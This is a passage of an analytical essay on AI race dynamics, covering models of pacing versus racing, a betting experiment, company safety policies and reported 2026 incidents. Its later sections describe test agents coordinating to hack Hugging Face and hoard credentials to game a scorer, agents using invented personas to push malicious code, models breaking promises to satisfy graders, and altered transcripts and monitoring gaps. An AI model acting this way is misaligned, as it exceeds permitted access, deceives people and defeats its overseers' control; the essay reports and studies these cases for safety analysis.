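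A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β. Suppose both firms are equally capable and exactly at the threshold. They can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as the threshold. If both pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits.

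These two costs separate three regions. As an invented example, suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both race, or both pace |
| Above 10% a year | Both pace; permanent racing is not an equilibrium |

If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant "effective" hazard under which racing from the threshold has the same value. Faster safety research lowers both limits because pacing then reduces growth by less. With g = 0.8, the limits would be 2% and 4%.

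In the middle region, the leader's choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to hold back too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader can wait at the threshold for its rival to catch up. If both then pace, they remain safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for temporary safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. That difference is less than 2%, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

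Above the upper limit, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival will never slow down, because nobody else is yet advanced enough to cause a disaster. If g is 0.5, a firm at the threshold with a year's lead can pace for two years before a racing rival catches up. A firm that is level or behind cannot keep the more capable system below the threshold by slowing down. This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a lead, but only if the builder uses the lead to slow down.

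Restraint is easier to sustain before capability gets far ahead of safety. If both firms are already far above the threshold, they may do better to keep racing than to go through a long pause that is still dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A firm or government that also cared about the people it would harm would be willing to hold back at a lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but in their model the safety threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. This is a large simplification for rivals that could fund safety research themselves.

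### Why hidden capabilities hurt restraint

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay during which a firm can see its own progress but not its rival's. A firm that secretly races for the length of the delay gains a lead of (1 − g) times that length over a rival that is still pacing. If g is 0.5 and the delay is a year, the lead equals six months of racing. The rival can respond once it finds out, but it cannot catch up if the first firm keeps racing.

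In the example with limits of 5% and 10%, assume that firms discount future profits at 15% a year. At a hazard of 5.5% a year, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is no longer than about a year. At 6%, the delay can be up to about two years. Above 10%, they can sustain pacing whatever the delay, because the danger itself discourages cheating.

This gives a reason to publish capabilities that doesn't arise in models where states choose their safety level only once. In those models, two states that learn they are evenly matched may each cut safety to get ahead. When rivals can keep responding, the same information lets each check that the other is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI models could provide this information. That would help a builder with an agreement to monitor, but it could still encourage a last-minute sprint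 if the rivals expect no further chance to respond.

### One company holds back and two go on

Gan estimates what one company in an industry of three could achieve by slowing down alone. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has its own system and can cause a disaster that destroys the value of all three. Each also chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable.

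When the companies race, each uses 50% of its computing power for this research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint value would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 5.8%. Also requiring the companies to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, instead of the usual 5%, would reduce the probability to 4.1%.

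The common rule nearly halts capability research at first. Companies devote only 0.06% of their computing power to it, but their total computing power doubles every six months and grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 47%.

Companies race because each bears the full cost of its own delay but gets only part of the benefit. Gan measures the benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard, the total hazard over the whole period. Under a common rule, the companies would delay another month if that lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would require a fall of about 8.3 points. Of that, 0.75 points come from its impatience for profits combined with its counting only a third of the danger it creates for the industry.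 The other 7.5 points come from its lower chance of winning the commercial prize if it slows down.

If one company alone adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is just over a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of the drop comes from removing the company's own contribution to the danger, because the probability would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals hadn't slowed at all.

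Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, he expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

Someone who worries more about disaster than about profits might still want to slow down alone. By Gan's formula, if there were no catastrophe, the company that holds back would have only about a 1% chance of winning the prize, instead of 33%. The overall probabilities would then be roughly as follows:

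| | Catastrophe | A rival wins safely | The company wins safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company races | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| The company holds back alone | 57% | 42% | 1% |

By racing, the company adds 18 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and removes about 26 points from the chance that a rival wins safely. Under the break-even rule, it should hold back alone if it thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a rival's success. One builder can therefore have good reason to stop even if the effect is small compared with that of a common rule. The result depends on Gan's assumption that each company adds its own danger. If all the danger came from whichever system finished first, holding back would do much less good.

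These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes the growth of computing power and the 50% research share, and sets the importance of arriving early so that racing companies choose that share. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and a racing company accepts a month's delay in exchange for a 1.7-percentage-point fall in cumulative hazard.

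The value of delay also depends on whether safety knowledge grows during the extra months. Gan assumes that it accumulates steadily and makes every later system less dangerous. Without this learning, slowing down in his model would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies bound by a common rule would choose full speed.

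## Whether people and companies in competition cut safety

The formal models assume that competitors give up safety when this improves their chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people faced this choice in a small race with real money. Participants, recruited online and matched in pairs, each played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

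In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while tied players got 50 each. Players also earned 1 point each in every round where both played safe and 2 each where both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

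Unsafe moves carried a private risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. Their chance of a setback was their share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

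### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they made unsafe moves. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both groups made unsafe moves about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

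The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. In a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

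The game's rules help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. The table gives each player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

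A single unsafe move turns a tie into a win and adds at most 10 percentage points of risk, so it is well worth making in all three groups. Emery-Xu and colleagues would call this an extremely decisive race between evenly matched competitors. The last row shows how much the players can lose by provoking each other. At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always play unsafe end up far worse off than two who always play safe. At 10%, the two unsafe players do slightly better, so much of the unsafe play in that group was sensible.

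### Responding to a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rival. If a player's own last move had been safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have played unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

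The other pattern is that players took less risk when they were ahead, provided both players had just played safe. Each step of lead then lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), enough to reduce a 50% chance of an unsafe move to 43%. The paper's title is based on this result, but the result loses statistical significance if the regression leaves out each player's first move. Players whose own last move was unsafe seem, if anything, to have taken more risk when they were ahead. In the simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were no safer than players who were behind. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the models in which the player who is behind gambles.

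The evidence that people follow a rival is stronger, though not conclusive. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient falls to 0.282 and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have settled into unsafe play together. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that each move depends on the whole history of the race, so the regressions do not isolate the effect of the rival's last move.

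They also built a model in which players follow one of four rules: always play safe, always play unsafe, or copy the rival's last move after starting with either a safe or an unsafe one. Players tend to switch to rules that earn more. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but it fits best when this tendency is weak. A player comparing two rules that differ by 50 points, half the prize, would switch to the better one only 62% of the time, which suggests that much of what people did was noise.

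### What a £2 prize can reveal about states

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. The first premise of the case against defensive AI depends on that comparison. Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, come closer to testing this. People often took more risk when it improved their relative standing, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. The effect varied with the details of the contest.

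The setback also differs from losing control of a superintelligence because it hurt only the player who took the risk. A government could be more reckless than the participants because others would bear part of the harm. It could also be more careful, since people willing to risk their own bonus may refuse to risk other people's lives. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

The small stakes matter for a similar reason. A typical winner earned more than 100 points, a loser earned perhaps 10 or 20, and a winner who had a setback earned nothing. Losing was therefore nearly as bad as the worst outcome, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.9. Participants also got £2 whatever happened in the race. A government that considers loss of control many times worse than defeat has a much lower enmity, and no outcome in this game was that much worse than losing. A government would also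 have months and a staff of advisers for such a decision, while participants had two minutes and decided alone.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies are much closer to the builders in this debate, and some have written competition into their safety rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic itself would then add little to the danger.

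This reasoning resembles the break-even comparison, which counts only the danger that a builder adds. It is sound if nobody else reacts. But if every company may relax its rules until they are just stricter than those of the least careful company, that company largely sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more careful than the other developer limits how far standards fall but doesn't stop them from falling.

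Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. This is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals, since the company gave that reason. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promised a delay if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. That exception suggests that its position in the race did matter, although a company might also cite its rivals to excuse something it wanted to do for the revenue.

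In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown. It is good evidence of how insiders see their situation, but it does not identify any precaution that a company skipped.

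### Shorter tests and ignored warnings

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. Its sources blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be true. Automated tests save time, but they mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for. One person who had tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 model told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

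The cause is harder to establish in a more recent case. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have been rushing to beat rivals, but they may also have thought the warnings were wrong. To blame competition, one would need to know whether they would have listened if OpenAI had had no rivals.

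Investors, like rivals, can push companies to cut safety. Martin notes that AI shares fell the week the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Basu, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. An agreement among rivals would remove only part of the pressure, because even a company with no competitors would have shareholders who wanted its products on sale soon.

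Some weakened commitments do not look like a result of competition. In the version of its framework that contained the clause about rivals, OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers it tracked most closely and left it to its usage policies. It also added new areas of study, including whether models could hide their abilities, copy themselves or undermine safeguards. The change to persuasion may have made some releases easier, but the additions are mostly about loss of control, the danger that critics of racing fear most. A company that wanted only to save time would have had little reason to add them.

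A month later, Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them. The added filters could block legitimate questions about biology, so the decision had a commercial cost. Anthropic still released the model on the day it announced the protections. This is broadly consistent with the models of races, in which companies accept somewhat inconvenient precautions more readily than ones that would make them lose their lead.

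### Competing to be safer

Amodei argues that competition can also raise safety standards, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence.

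The mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety. It should work best for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a risk report. A rival is less likely to follow a company that withholds its best model for six months, because the delay might hurt the rival more than losing a few recruits would.

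Amodei still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also admits to a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. But this is his own account of a strategy he chose, and nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved without Anthropic.

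### The White House Accord

In principle, companies can avoid the cost of acting alone by adopting the same precautions together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

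- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an outside auditor or evaluator who tests the controls independently
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others

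These are real additions, at least on paper. The third layer resembles the access for outside evaluators that Amodei proposed earlier that month, and Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. His example may have influenced the other companies. The accord also followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their tests. After that publicity, even a company without competitors would have had reason to promise better controls.

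The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Judging whether the companies have kept their promises will depend partly on what the auditors find and publish.

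Better audits could make each system safer, but as Gan notes, the accord does not limit speed. All six signatories are American, so it also does nothing to reassure a company that fears a Chinese rival. The companies agreed on precautions that would not set any of them back in the race.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic did announce a delay of at least six weeks, which moved pretraining, the first main stage of its next model's training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the essay's paragraph on the decision, which gives two main aims, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)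 adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, the delay used up almost half of its lead. The delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of the 6 to 12 months that he gives as the usual upper limit of the American lead over China. Anthropic delayed without waiting for anyone else to agree, so competition does not make unilateral restraint impossible.

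Competition may still have limited how far Anthropic went or influenced when it acted. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic could delay with less risk of losing ground because OpenAI had also had to slow down over its own safety problems and Chinese companies were falling behind. This is speculation, but it fits the February policy, which promised a delay only if Anthropic was in the lead. Better security would also protect that lead by making it harder for rivals to steal a model instead of building their own.

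Another commenter asks whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have recently finished training one set of models and had other uses for its computers. A third replies that if the company used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. An outside auditor could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's planned and actual use of computing power, if the company gave the auditor access to both.

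Even a real delay may achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the group whose scenario Gan used, that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The effect can be this small because pausing one company's training run does not stop its other research or its competitors' work. The estimate comes from a model of the future, so its precision is doubtful, but even with considerable error the postponement would be much shorter than six weeks.

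Anthropic's separate promise of a 14-day wait may have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about four months. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

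A larger delay would require companies to give up much more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with auditors verifying this. They estimate that starting this limit in January 2027 would delay an explosive improvement in AI by about a year, which they still expect to be too little to prevent AI from taking over. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

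## How likely the builder is to lose control of its own system

The value of delaying a system depends on how dangerous it would have been. The level of danger is an assumption in the models of races, so direct evidence of it has to come from systems that people have already built. Many of those systems' failures, however, have nothing to do with losing control.

### Four ways a system can harm its builder

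A system malfunctions when it makes a mistake in the job its builder gave it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the soldiers in charge had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry found in 2004 that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. Both cases were malfunctions rather than misalignment, because the Patriot was doing what it was built to do, destroying incoming missiles, but had mistaken the jets for missiles.

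In a hijacking, an enemy takes control of the system. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was that the thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools. They could have taken every other step without AI. The aim came from the thieves, so this was not misalignment.

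Hijacking is a particular worry for a defence. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, and warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its AI. This danger counts as domination in the break-even comparison, because a rival that hijacks the builder's AI gains power over the builder. The risk of hijacking makes the defence less valuable even if the system never acts on an aim of its own.

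Misalignment can lead to an action that people can still stop, or to a lasting loss of control. Critics of defensive AI fear a lasting loss of control most, but nobody has seen one yet. The misaligned actions observed so far are useful mainly as evidence of how one might begin.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, the company had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The research model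 took most of the actions that followed.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated the others and sent them hundreds of assignments. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own account of the incident.

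The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer made no such check, so days of hacking did not improve their results.

Hugging Face was affected most. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, misused an account at another firm and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

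Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. It faded on 12 and 13 July, when many of the agents' runs ended and their search had found little that would help them fool the scorer. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and began shutting down the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and four days later it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. Switching the system off worked, so this was a misaligned action that people could still stop. The weakness was in detection, because OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity only after the attack had faded.

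In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined anyway, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to the agents' general inclination to help their peers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, while others refused to take part. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their assigned problem and began collecting passwords and access that the group might use later. Critics of defensive AI expect a dangerous system to gather power this way whatever its final aim, although here the aim was only a better score.

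A state would want an autonomous cyber defence with much the same qualities as the research model, such as finding flaws nobody else has found, working with thousands of copies of itself and not giving up. It might have to remove some of the usual safeguards, since filters that block hacking can also block defensive work. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it added the instructions and software from its public products. A defender could keep many of these protections, but somebody would still have to test the system without them to learn what it can do.

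### The incident at the AI Security Institute

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

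In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's staff investigated on 28 July after a security alert, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says that in several cases the agents' attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

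Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't be read as failure rates, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. To the extent that they did, the incident is evidence of bad judgement about where they were, and weaker evidence that they would knowingly deceive real people.

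Impossible tasks played a part in both incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed by permitted means, though others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Testers can remove impossible tasks once they find them, but a defensive AI would keep meeting them, for example when an attack comes from computers it has no permission to enter.

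### Models that work for the grade

OpenAI's agents kept hacking because of what they believed a scorer wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training itself makes models put what they believe a scorer wants ahead of what their developers want. The researchers call this tendency reward-seeking.

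In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that works for the grade and a model that works for its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers set the two against each other:

1. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.
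2. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. They gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted tool, and had it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

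| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training had made the model's honesty depend far more on what the grader seemed to reward. The researchers found the same trend in 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which of two ways to write a loop. The grader's influence grew during training, while that of other authorities changed little.

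As the bottom row shows, the later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so a builder with a good grader might get good behaviour. But the model would be behaving well because it expected a grade, and an autonomous system in a real conflict may meet situations that nobody is grading. Such a model could also do well on safety tests by working out what the testers wanted. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, although their o3 versions came from one training run and had not had the safety training that a released model gets.

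If good test results prove less than they seem to, builders have to rely more on watching what their systems do. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had since repaired the gaps affecting its production safeguards. METR has not evaluated the repairs, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

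### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it shows how a builder could permanently lose control. To escape for good, a system would have to keep running on computers its builder can't reach, avoid discovery or survive it, and go on pursuing its aim after its original task ended. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. They ran on OpenAI's machines, and most of the agents that led the attack were gone within days because their runs had ended. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

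The agents also made little effort to hide from people. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current systems are still relatively bad at concealing misconduct from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found it plausible that agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that this finding applied to minimal deployments, and that a tester placed inside Anthropic found the models too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet.

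Selection effects also skew this evidence. Both July incidents happened in tests that had removed normal safeguards, and people who study misalignment go looking for it. Anthropic advises caution about the frequencies from one of its audits because the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures".

The sceptics are right that no incident so far shows a system surviving a determined attempt to shut it down. Their case is weaker on persistence, because the agents' work continued after individual agents had stopped. In early July, OpenAI's staff erased an earlier message board when they rebuilt the software that hosted it, and by 8 July agents had made another. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI could still shut down all the agents because it controlled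 the machines.

Their argument about concealment also won't hold for long if models keep improving. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In every case they saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people, but some of the same skills could be used to fool people. Rein warns that logs are useful only if agents can't tamper with them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The incidents establish that systems can now take the early steps towards a loss of control, but not how likely the later steps are.

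### What experts expect

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19%.

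The survey asked other respondents about the same outcome from future AI advances in general, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16%. Disaster from one cause cannot be more likely than disaster from any cause, so these answers are not precise to within a factor of two. The questions also set no deadline, and only about 15% of the researchers invited took part.

Rendall and colleagues report that participants in the survey, which is now three years old, gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but that many now expect this within a decade. More than half of the participants also thought that technological progress was at least as likely as not to become more than ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. Such an acceleration would be close to the sudden leap that Katzke and Futerman consider dangerous.

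The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports a more recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself in September 2026, he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. These views are compatible if most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, but Hubinger's view of current models suggests that the annual risk starts lower and rises.

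His figure is for extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. Humanity could permanently lose control of AI and survive, or die out because someone deliberately misused an AI.

A builder also can't use either estimate directly in the break-even comparison, which counts only the danger that its own project adds. Both estimates cover every developer in the world, including those that would continue even if this builder did not.

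### How much of the danger comes from haste

If the danger to a builder comes mostly from haste, it can avoid most of that danger by building slowly. If the danger would be nearly as great without a race, slowing down helps little, and the safe choice is not to build the system.

More time might have prevented a good deal of what went wrong at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same software, but they advised that the run did not need to stop. The tests resumed on 7 July, two days after OpenAI took the compromised system offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning,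 but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

None of this proves that competition was to blame, since people with plenty of time also ignore alarms. AISI has no product to release and no rival to beat, yet it had a similar incident in the same month. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. An organisation outside the race can therefore lose track of its agents, although the speed of the race can still be part of the reason, because the competing companies decide how fast the models change.

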